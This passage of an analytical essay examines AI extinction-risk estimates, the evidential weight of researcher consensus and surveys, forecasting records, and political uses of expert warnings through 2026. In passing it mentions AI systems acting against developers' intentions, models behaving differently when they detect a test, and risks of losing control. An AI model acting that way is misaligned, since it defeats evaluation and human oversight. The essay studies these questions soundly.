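Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the essay against the one-sentence statement, rejects this use of probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

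Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past cases of extinction from AI. Data on smaller harms would not make up for this. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that the number of deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a very low risk, but only from current technology. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining the record of small impacts with physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. A forecaster therefore has to rely on personal judgement, which others might trust if she has been right before.

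Narayanan and Kapoor show why a good track record doesn't establish that a forecaster is accurate about rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But their forecasts would differ on only about 1% of events, and each difference would barely affect her score. Telling the two apart reliably would take around 100 million forecasts with the logarithmic score and around a trillion with the Brier score, both standard measures of accuracy.

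They also think the available estimates are probably too high, because people who believe AI is immensely powerful are more likely to work on it. They object most to burdensome restrictions, such as limits on releasing AI models openly, because a government should be able to justify these to the people who lose out. They want policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would be "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible".

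This is a serious problem for the slowdown because its threshold of 1.25% falls among the estimates of well-informed people, and no track record can show which of them are right. The problem is less serious for the research programme, since most published estimates are far above its threshold of 0.0125%. As Shulman and Thornley write of catastrophic risks in general, it "often suffices that the risks exceed some low value". But if the estimates are all too high for the same reason, their distance from the threshold gives little assurance that the risk exceeds it.

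A research programme can pass Narayanan and Kapoor's own test if it also reduces ordinary harms enough to pay for itself. Shulman and Thornley make this kind of argument about pandemics. They cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. At that figure, cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, whatever one thinks about the risk of extinction.

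But the test is too strict in close cases. If the billion-dollar programme brought $900 million in ordinary benefits, it would fail, even though a probability of catastrophe of only 0.00125%, or one in 80,000, would justify the remaining $100 million. Someone who refuses to fund the programme is assuming a lower risk than that, even if they never state a number.

Aryeh Englander made a related point in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. He argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, they can't be confident that restrictions on AI would probably increase it. He also thought policies should be helpful if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict other people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it applies much more to a slowdown than to research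 grants.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends numerical probability estimates. She worked at Metaculus, a forecasting website, and rightly notes that words such as "negligible" are also estimates, only vaguer ones. Her argument is a better reason to state estimates openly than to rely on them for a decision that costs trillions.

### Precaution without an exact probability

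A government could decide without estimating p by asking which mistake would be worse. If it funds the research and there was never any danger, it wastes $1 billion. If it refuses and the catastrophe was certain without the research, it gives up a reduction in risk worth $8 trillion. Funding the research therefore avoids the worse mistake.

The same argument supports the slowdown, where the two mistakes would cost $2 trillion and $160 trillion. It also supports spending on defences against an alien invasion. A sensible precautionary rule should therefore require some evidence that the danger is real.

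*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, by Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes describing such evidence with two measures. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is what the evidence against it has not ruled out. If a die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides you haven't seen, your Belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because you know of one star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because four sides could have one. Your best guess at the probability might be 1/3, since one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

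Lohn applies this to a study in which sceptics put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and worried participants put it at 25%. Both groups could have the same Belief of 0.05%. The sceptics might think they have strong evidence against a catastrophe, while the worried participants might think almost nothing is known either way. Nobody asked the participants about this, so it is only a possibility, but it would mean the two groups disagree about how much is unknown rather than about the evidence of danger.

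If so, both groups could support the research programme on the evidence of danger alone, because 0.05% is above its threshold of 0.0125%. The slowdown's threshold of 1.25% is well above their Belief but far below their Plausibility of at least 50%, so whether to support it would depend on how much weight they give to what nobody knows.

Lohn admits that experts who report Belief and Plausibility are still trying to "quantify the unknowable" and that different rules for combining their answers can give different results. His proposal could make disagreements clearer, but a government would still have to decide how cautious to be.

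### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

If L is large enough, almost any p will justify almost any cost. Some philosophers count everyone who might ever live among the losses from extinction. If that made L a million times larger than in the table, the threshold for the $2 trillion slowdown would be about one in 80 million. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God.

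The problem also arises outside AI. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about the fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth, multiplies $5 million per life by the world's population and finds that the result looks very bad for colliders. At that value, a one-in-a-million chance of disaster equals an expected loss of about $34 billion.

Shulman and Thornley agree that a government that counted all future people would have to cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They count only people alive today, who would gain enough from the proposed measures to justify the cost. The $8 × 10¹⁵ in the table also counts only people alive today. With that figure, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe would justify spending only $160,000 on the slowdown, so very small probabilities no longer outweigh everything else.

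### Other uses of the money

A measure can be worth more than it costs and still be a poor use of money. Suppose the billion dollars could instead save 200,000 lives in poor countries, at $5,000 each. Valued at $1 million each, those lives are worth $200 billion. The research would then have to prevent an average loss of more than $200 billion to be the better choice, which raises its threshold from 0.0125% to 2.5%. The pessimist would still choose the research, but the sceptic would not.

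This comparison matters only if the money would otherwise go to something that effective. Shulman and Thornley argue that their measures would save American lives more cheaply than many existing transport and environmental rules. Their case is weaker by the standards used for medical spending. If a year of healthy life is worth $100,000, the benefits come to about $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000, a figure American analysts often use but Shulman and Thornley consider out of date, the benefits would be only half the cost, although they believe many of the individual measures would still be worth their cost.

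## How much evidence the agreement of many researchers gives

To use thresholds like those in the previous section, people need an estimate of the risk, and most have to get it from experts. The number of experts who agree matters less than it seems to, and less than how they reached their opinions and what they are expert in.

*Experts* (Goldman 2001), a philosophy paper, lists five kinds of evidence that laypeople can use to choose between experts who disagree: the arguments on each side, how many other experts agree, the experts' credentials, their interests and biases, and their past record.

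Experts' arguments and credentials do little to help a layperson judge who is right about AI risk. A layperson who cannot follow the technical points may still notice that only one side answers every objection, which Goldman treats as a modest sign of greater expertise. But in the 2022 forecasting tournament, both sides answered each other for months. Credentials don't help much either, since Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award and disagree about extinction. A layperson can still consider how many experts hold each view, their past records and their interests.

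### When a second opinion adds anything

If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, the agreement of a thousand of them gives no more evidence than his opinion alone. Goldman shows that the same is true of a follower who agrees only some of the time, provided the follower is as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right.

Suppose two experts, X and Y, both believe a claim H. Their agreement should multiply the odds that H is true by the product of two ratios:

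- P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)
- P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)

The first ratio measures the evidence from X's opinion alone. Y's agreement adds evidence for H only if the second ratio is above 1. If Y would agree with X 80% of the time whether or not H is true, the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. If Y would agree 80% of the time when H is true but only 40% of the time when it is false, Y's agreement doubles the odds that H is true.

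A researcher's opinion can add evidence even if they learned the reasons for it from another researcher. Goldman accepts an opinion as partly independent if the person who holds it listened to someone else's reasons, looked for objections and would probably have noticed a mistake. A researcher who started to worry after checking Hinton's arguments therefore adds some evidence. One who worries only because Hinton does adds none, but would give the same answer in a survey.

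### Why 1,329 answers may count as about 20

Each person's error has a private part and a part shared with others. Averaging many answers cancels most of the private part but leaves the shared part. If n judgements are equally reliable and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judgements.

In 2023, 1,329 researchers answered the AI Impacts question about safety research. If the correlation between their judgments were only 0.05, they would count as about 20 independent researchers (1,329 / (1 + 1,328 × 0.05)).

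| Correlation of errors (ρ) | 20 people | 100 people | 1,329 people | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 1,329 | none |
| 0.01 | 17 | 50 | 93 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

However many people answer, they give no more evidence than 1/ρ independent respondents would, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived limits of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. With ρ at 0.05, doubling the AI Impacts sample would add the equivalent of about a seventh of an independent respondent. Adding a hundred people from another field, whose errors were equally correlated with one another's but not with those of AI researchers, would add the equivalent of about 17.

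This doesn't change the survey's margin of error. The 1,329 answers are still a good measure of what those who reply think, leaving aside non-response bias. The smaller number applies when someone uses the respondents' opinions as evidence that those opinions are right.

The difference can be large. Suppose each independent judge is right 60% of the time and a reader starts with even odds. If 20 such judges split 14 to 6, the reader should be about 96% confident in the majority. If the 20 answers provide only as much evidence as five independent judges would, the same 70% majority should raise the reader's confidence to about 69%. This conversion is rough because the formula applies to averages, not votes. Treating all 1,329 answers as independent would imply that the majority is almost certainly right, which nobody should believe about a disputed question.

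The value of 0.05 is only an illustration. Measuring ρ would require comparing researchers' errors on questions with known answers, and nobody knows the answer to the question about priority. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) made this kind of measurement for nine AI models that judge other models' work. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Human researchers are probably less alike than these models, but even a much smaller correlation would matter in a survey of more than a thousand people.

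AI researchers probably share several sources of error. They meet the same few arguments for and against catastrophe, read press coverage of the same famous scientists, and often have teachers or employers in common. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), a psychological study, notes that people who follow the same news and websites can come to agree without becoming more accurate. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites an experiment in which people's predictions became more alike after they saw one another's, and says that this can make a crowd perform worse. Respondents to the 2023 survey had just lived through months of publicity about two open letters on AI risk.

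That publicity cannot be the main source of support for safety research, because support was almost as high among the researchers surveyed in 2019. Older shared sources, such as textbooks and supervisors, could still have influenced both groups.

The overlap is easier to see among the public documents. Bengio's name is on the one-sentence statement, the International AI Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus and the September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion, so treating these as four separate confirmations means counting him four times.

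### Could shared knowledge explain the agreement?

Boaz Miller, a philosopher at the University of Haifa, argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that agreement is a reason to believe a claim only when shared knowledge best explains the agreement, because people can also agree for other reasons, such as a common bias or a common enemy. He sets three conditions, which a group can meet to varying degrees: its members use the same standards of evidence, several kinds of evidence appear to support the claim, and the members are socially diverse.

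The surveys give little sign that respondents applied shared standards. Miller discusses the sociologist Steve Fuller's distinction between an essential consensus, which a group reaches by common standards, and an accidental one, which people reach separately for private reasons. Fuller's typical example of an accidental consensus is agreement in a poll, since pollsters don't check that everyone understood the question the same way. The AI Impacts result fits this description closely, because respondents could have had different risks in mind and there is no common method for deciding how much safety research is enough.

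Documents that experts write together are better evidence, because the writers have to agree on common terms. But they can choose terms vague enough to hide a dispute. Miller gives the example of the 1994 UN population conference in Cairo, where delegates could agree partly because phrases such as "family planning" remained open to interpretation. The term "AI safety" can hide disagreement in the same way.

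Whether the second condition is met depends on the claim. Laboratory tests, incidents such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and theoretical arguments all support the claim that AI systems sometimes act in ways their developers did not intend. These kinds of evidence are different enough that one faulty method is unlikely to explain them all. The claim that AI could cause human extinction depends much more on argument, because there are no past examples and the tests involve systems that cannot yet do such damage.

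The researchers are socially diverse in some ways but not others. Researchers from both the United States and China contributed to the Singapore Consensus, so a single country's politics or press is unlikely to explain what they agreed on. But women were less likely than men to answer the AI Impacts survey, and everyone invited to take it had published at a handful of venues. Miller wants diversity partly because it protects against influences nobody has thought of, much as assigning patients at random in a clinical trial balances unknown differences between them.

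He also criticises Goldman's emphasis on independence. People who divide up a problem and criticise one another's work may reach a better conclusion than people who never speak, even though their opinions become less independent. The International AI Safety Report's writers discussed the evidence, which is a good reason to give the report more weight than the formula for separate judgements would.

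When a consensus fails Miller's conditions, the experts' agreement adds nothing to the reasons they have for the claim. The claim may still be true, and individual experts may have excellent reasons for it, so a reader who doubts the value of the seven-in-ten figure can be convinced by the evidence on how AI systems behave.

### What AI researchers are expert in

The claim "Society should prioritise AI safety research more" depends on how AI systems can fail, how capable and widespread they will become, whether research would help, and how much people should give up to reduce the danger. Decisions about a bridge involve similar kinds of question. An engineer who inspects the bridge knows how bridges fail, but she may have no special ability to predict traffic in 2050, and the council can decide without her whether the bridge matters more than a school.

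AI researchers have an advantage on the first and third of these. They know from their own work that a system can pass every test and then fail on unfamiliar data, or score well by a method nobody intended. They also know how little anyone can tell from looking inside a large model. Few economists or legislators have this experience, and it is directly relevant to whether current methods are reliable enough. So when most researchers say the field does too little work on safety, they are partly reporting what they regularly see.

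Building AI systems gives researchers much more practice at understanding the technology than at predicting how governments, companies and criminals will use it over several decades. Researchers also have no special authority on questions of value, such as how much present benefit is worth giving up to protect future people.

Goldman distinguishes experts who know the right answers in their field from those who only know the evidence and what prominent researchers think of it. On extinction, we can currently recognise AI researchers only as the second kind, because nobody can check their answers. Many of those surveyed don't qualify even as that, because they barely knew the main safety concepts. Most of the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey were not chosen for eminence, though *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes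 them as "leading experts". The paper cites their forecast of when AI will outperform people at nearly all tasks, which was not about their own specialities.

The philosopher Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, asks why anyone should assume an expert's judgement is evidence at all. Goldman's best answer is a record of success that outsiders can check. Most people cannot predict the date of a distant eclipse, but anyone can see on the day whether the astronomer was right.

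### AI researchers' record as forecasters

AI researchers' forecasts of AI progress do not have an impressive record, and they depend heavily on how the question is asked. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 AI Impacts data on when machines will outperform people at every task. Respondents asked for the number of years until this was 50% likely gave a median of 20. Those asked for its probability within a fixed number of years gave a median of 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years.

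Asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the answers even more. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that they would be able to take over every occupation by 2110. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so it is hard to see why the second would take 63 years longer. Adamczewski finds that people have quoted the earlier date far more often. When he combined both questions, the median respondent gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of respondents put the chance by 2048 between 1% and 60%.

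The forecasts have also tended to predict slower progress than occurred. The predicted date for machines doing every task moved 18 years earlier between the 2022 and 2024 surveys. Good forecasters also revise their dates, but they should move them later about as often as earlier. In the 2022 tournament, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated short-term progress.

More recent forecasts show the same pattern. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, an AI model could complete four times out of five by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median forecast would be right only if the record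 rose by less than a tenth in the remaining seven months, after doubling in three weeks, so the median expert very probably underestimated progress. The panel also includes economists and policy specialists, so AI researchers are responsible for only part of the error.

The same panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. If many forecasters err in the same direction, their errors are probably correlated, and averaging more of their answers will not remove them.

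This record is a reason to expect powerful AI sooner than the median expert says, but it does not show that experts' risk estimates are too low. An expert whose estimate is low because she expects decades to prepare should raise it, but one who expects developers to keep control of even very powerful systems need not. The median risk estimates did not change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, although the forecast date for machines doing every task moved 13 years earlier. In the tournament, there was likewise no clear link between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their estimates of extinction risk.

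Poor forecasts weaken one argument for complacency, because policymakers who plan to act only when experts say that dangerous systems are a few years away may get less warning than they expect.

### How this differs from the consensus on climate change

In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2004), Naomi Oreskes examined 928 abstracts of research papers and found none that disputed human-caused warming. In *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (2013), John Cook and colleagues rated nearly 12,000 abstracts. About two-thirds took no position on the cause of warming, and 97% of the rest said or implied that people were responsible. When Cook and colleagues asked researchers to rate their own papers, they got almost the same percentage.

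These studies concern the cause of a change that scientists have already measured. Thermometers record the warming, satellites and ocean instruments track the heat, and physics explains why carbon dioxide traps it. These methods have different weaknesses, so the agreement nearly meets Miller's second condition. Papers also have to present data or reasoning that other scientists can challenge, whereas a survey respondent can answer in a few seconds.

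A similar count of AI papers would provide little evidence about catastrophe. A paper on faster image recognition does not test whether AI could escape human control, so it can't be counted as agreement or dissent. A more useful count would cover experiments on specific claims, such as the claim that models behave differently when they detect a test. It might show a strong consensus on some of those claims without settling how likely extinction is.

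The agreement among AI researchers is also much narrower. Miller doesn't require unanimity, but in his example of a genuine consensus, that HIV causes AIDS, the few dissenters are far outside the mainstream. Seven in ten AI researchers say they want more safety research, and the three in ten who don't say this are too large a share of the field to be far outside its mainstream.

Climate scientists' agreement on the cause of warming does not settle how much damage warming will do or what a government should spend to prevent it. Those questions involve forecasts and values, as questions about AI risk do. A politician who says that AI risk has a consensus "like climate change" is comparing one of the least settled parts of AI research with the best-established part of climate science.

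### Incentives to alarm and to reassure

Incentives can distort opinions that people hold sincerely. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors and 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. His argument doesn't require anyone to have lied, because researchers can choose questions, comparisons and words that favour their sponsors without noticing.

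People who work in AI have incentives both to play down the danger and to exaggerate it. A company's employees may lose money if regulators delay its products, which gives them a reason to think the danger is manageable. But a warning that a system may be dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes The Economist as writing that some of the grandest claims about AI may come "with at least one eye on marketing". People who work on AI safety can expect more grants and attention if others take the risk seriously, while researchers in other areas may lose both.

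This last group includes most of the AI Impacts respondents. If budgets are fixed, those who ask for more safety research risk losing money for their own projects, which makes their answer more credible. They take no such risk if they expect the money to come from elsewhere or think they could describe their own work as safety research.

The influence of reputation is harder to judge from outside. A researcher who warns of extinction may look foolish to colleagues who regard the idea as science fiction. Someone who works at an organisation founded to prevent extinction may lose standing or a job by calling the danger exaggerated. An anonymous survey protects both, but it can't undo the effect of hearing only one side at work for years.

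Experts may also hide their disagreements to protect their field. In 1956, leading American geneticists signed a common report on atomic radiation despite major differences over what dose was safe. According to a historical study that Miller cites, they feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty. AI researchers could have similar motives for appearing to agree, either to get governments to act or to keep them from intervening.

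Separate pressures can favour the same mistake instead of cancelling out. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, which turned out to be mostly caused by bacteria. Miller describes several unrelated reasons why the error lasted. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory, accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach, and drug companies earned more from long-term antacids than from a single course of antibiotics.

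The claim that very powerful AI systems will arrive soon is the one most exposed to this problem. It helps companies raise money and safety organisations raise concern, so their agreement on it is weaker evidence than it would be if the claim hurt one of them. But so far, the forecasts that outsiders can check have underestimated the pace of progress more often than they have overestimated it.

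## How the statements and surveys have been used in politics

Politicians have cited AI researchers' warnings in support of a summit, a state law and a permanent ban. They usually quote famous scientists, not surveys, and some have claimed more agreement than exists. The warnings helped get AI risk onto the political agenda, but by early December 2026 the US Congress had passed none of the main bills that would require AI companies to reduce that risk.

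### 2023: the one-sentence statement and the British summit

A week before the Bletchley Park summit, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, quoted the one-sentence statement in full. He attributed it to "hundreds of the world's leading AI experts", a slight overstatement because the signatories also included lawyers, philosophers and company executives who are not scientists. Otherwise he used it carefully. He called a complete loss of control one of the "most unlikely but extreme cases", acknowledged that some experts think it will never happen, and told people not to lose sleep over it. But he argued that leaders had to act because the consequences would be so serious and the technology's own developers were worried.

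Sunak claimed that experts agreed reducing AI risk should be a priority, but not that they agreed on how likely the risks were or what policies to adopt. He said Britain would not "rush to regulate", announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, and proposed an international panel of experts.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had cited the same warning in September to support a global panel modelled on the UN's climate panel (ANSA, 2023). The signatories had not asked for such a panel, but a body that assesses the evidence is a modest response to a warning that includes no estimate of the risk's probability.

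The United States announced its own institute in the week of the summit, and further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. It is hard to tell whether the statement caused any of this. The best evidence that it had an effect is the timing. Sunak wrote soon after the statement's release that the government was looking at it carefully, and ITPro Today reported that within days he was at the White House promoting a summit.

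However, the British government had announced its £100 million AI taskforce, the forerunner of the institute, in April, five weeks before the statement. The Herald reported that Sunak had discussed existential threats with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic the week before the statement came out. All three later signed it, so he had already heard the warning privately from some of its signatories. The UK Government said its own paper on AI risks also drew on intelligence assessments. The EU had proposed its AI law in 2021. The statement probably made it easier for Sunak to defend a summit in public, but he might well have held one without it.

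Researchers' support held up better than political interest. In May 2024 the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) publicised a complaint by 25 scientists that governments had done too little since Bletchley. The university called their article an "expert consensus paper", but agreement among 25 co-authors does not show a wider consensus. In December 2024, 72% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey wanted more safety research, a slightly higher share than before Bletchley. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain did not sign the final declaration.

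### 2024: eminent researchers on both sides of a Californian bill

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

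Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill and called it the minimum for effective regulation. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies also backed it. LeCun and Ng opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose image database helped start the modern AI boom. Li feared that the bill would discourage companies from sharing their models openly and so harm universities and small firms.

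Politicians on both sides could therefore cite experts who agreed with them. Nancy Pelosi, then the member of Congress for San Francisco, opposed the bill and referred people to Li's criticism. Wiener could cite two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, and his opponents could cite the third. These experts' positions did not show what most AI researchers thought of the bill. Seven in ten of those surveyed wanted more safety research, but that is weak evidence of whether they would accept liability for developers.

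Li's objection was mostly about the burdens the bill would impose and whom it would hurt. She could have shared Hinton's fears and still opposed it, so her opposition alone does not make her a sceptic of AI risk. LeCun had the further objection that the danger was greatly exaggerated.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He did not deny that AI could cause a catastrophe. He then asked Li and other academics to advise the state. A year later he signed Wiener's milder follow-up, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

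Researchers who had disagreed about liability could more easily accept a duty to disclose. Wiener has since won Pelosi's former seat in Congress. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that he wants federal safety standards with independent checks and fines. That is closer to his failed bill than to the one that became law.

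### September 2026: warnings from inside the companies

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the race to build self-improving superintelligence was "gambling with our lives" (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*). His post had more than 115 million views within about a day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before he would have received any of his shares in the company. That timing makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing for Anthropic, although it doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

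Fortune (2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees confirmed parts of his account. One was Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science, who wrote that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone. "Could" is compatible with a very small probability, and it is unclear how many colleagues he meant by "we." Hubinger's own estimate of the chance was above 10% within a decade.

Paul Christiano also supported the warning. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". SiliconANGLE noted that hundreds of people responded to Coxon, and that many were alarmed while others expressed doubts.

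Later that month Palisade Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It had recorded 22 interviews in total. According to SMARTmania, the organisers acknowledge that the sample is not representative, because they approached people they knew, people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and members of safety teams were overrepresented. Like a list of signatories, the interviews can't show how many colleagues share the participants' views.

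The interviews are useful mainly because some interviewees criticised their own side's arguments. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind advised viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, rejected the claim that companies can slow down only if all of them do. He said they were "overplaying" the coordination problem, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

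Irving was responding to the heads of the companies. On 12 September Amodei had called for the industry to slow its pace, and Altman had quickly agreed. Both their companies released new models the same month, although OpenAI held back a more powerful one. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that Anthropic had abandoned one of its unilateral safety commitments in February. A company can believe that everyone should slow down and still refuse to go first, so its conduct doesn't prove that the warning was insincere. But companies may take a long time to act on their own warnings if governments leave it to them.

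President Trump did not want to slow down the AI industry, which he saw as vital to international competition and the stock market. He had already accepted some oversight, and in June signed an order that set up voluntary government tests of the most advanced models, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. On 29 September he signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord's main measures, such as internal and external auditors, as voluntary, and reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

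The accord resembles what experts had asked for in one respect, which is that it includes outside audits. In the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, 98% of the specialists agreed that AI companies should have such audits, but they were not asked whether the law should require them. Trump and the companies could therefore adopt a measure that nearly all the specialists supported while leaving each company free to drop it.

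### October to December 2026: many bills and few votes

In mid-September, senators had three AI bills before them, none with a date for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). The House was in recess until November. In the 3 November elections, Democrats won control of both chambers, starting in January 2027.

| Proposal | What it would do | Position by early December |
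|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Require audits and incident reports, and let the government suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Its Democratic co-author was rewriting it, without her Republican partner's agreement so far |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal agency exists | Senator Bernie Sanders planned to reintroduce it in January |
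| AI Kill Switch Act | Require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and let the government order it | Its sponsor planned to pursue it in the new Congress |

More than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The caucus plans to help write bills and to advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions. Its members agree that reducing AI risk should be a priority, but the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas could get into a final law.

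Even people who work on AI safety disagreed about the details. The FRONTIER Act, a 269-page draft bill released in June, would have required companies to hire licensed auditors and stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Transformer called it the best and most serious AI safety bill so far, but reported that the safety community was divided over whether it was good enough. Supporters thought federal law was urgent, while others did not want to give up the states' power to pass stricter laws, and an estimate of extinction risk would not settle that disagreement.

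The election is also weak evidence of public concern about extinction. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but the question combined the two. Data centres can raise electricity bills and disturb neighbours with noise. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that voters passed 46 of 47 local measures to restrict data centres. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on permits and energy costs, including those of data centres. By contrast, environmental damage was the greatest worry in only 1.3% of AI researchers' answers to a University College London survey. Voters and researchers may both want politicians to act on AI, but for largely different reasons.

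On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. He also called for a legal limit on how fast AI can improve itself. On the same day, the leaders of OpenAI proposed "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, according to *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026). These commitments and proposals were more specific than anything company heads had signed before, and the delay at least required Anthropic to give something up.

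Two days later Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only a president can formally declare one. Sanders said he was no expert but listened to the experts, and he quoted Hinton, Bengio, Hubinger, Amodei and Musk on the dangers. He then asked for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

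Hinton has signed a call for a ban on superintelligence that would end if scientists agreed it was safe and the public supported it. Sanders's bill would ban it permanently. Amodei wants a limit on how fast AI is developed. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, OpenAI has described raising its proposed limits gradually as safety methods improve. Sanders quoted the company heads as evidence of danger and did not claim they supported his bill, but a listener could easily have assumed they did.

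### Where political claims go beyond the evidence

Sanders had claimed much more agreement in June, when he told the Senate that "all of the experts" say AI is "an existential threat to humanity", according to the Congressional Record (2026). LeCun's disagreement alone refutes this. In the December 2024 AI Impacts survey, about half the respondents also put the chance of extinction or disempowerment below 10%. Later in the same speech, Sanders said, accurately, that Hinton and "many other experts" worry about losing control of AI. He then proposed that the public own half the shares of the largest AI companies, a proposal on which expertise in machine learning has almost no bearing.

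In his December speech, Sanders said that AI smarter than people is something "most scientists believe could happen in the very near future", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). If "could" means a one-in-ten chance, the claim has some support from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, whose combined forecast gave a 10% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2027. If it means "probably will", the claim conflicts with the survey. The 2024 forecast did not reach 50% until 2042.

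Numbers are easy to misuse in the same way. When a survey's median is 10%, that figure describes the researchers' answers rather than the actual risk, and most of them gave a higher or lower figure. A politician would misuse it by saying that AI "has a 10% chance" of ending humanity. Sanders instead cited one man's estimate, Hinton's 10% to 20% within a few decades, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. Hinton himself has said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

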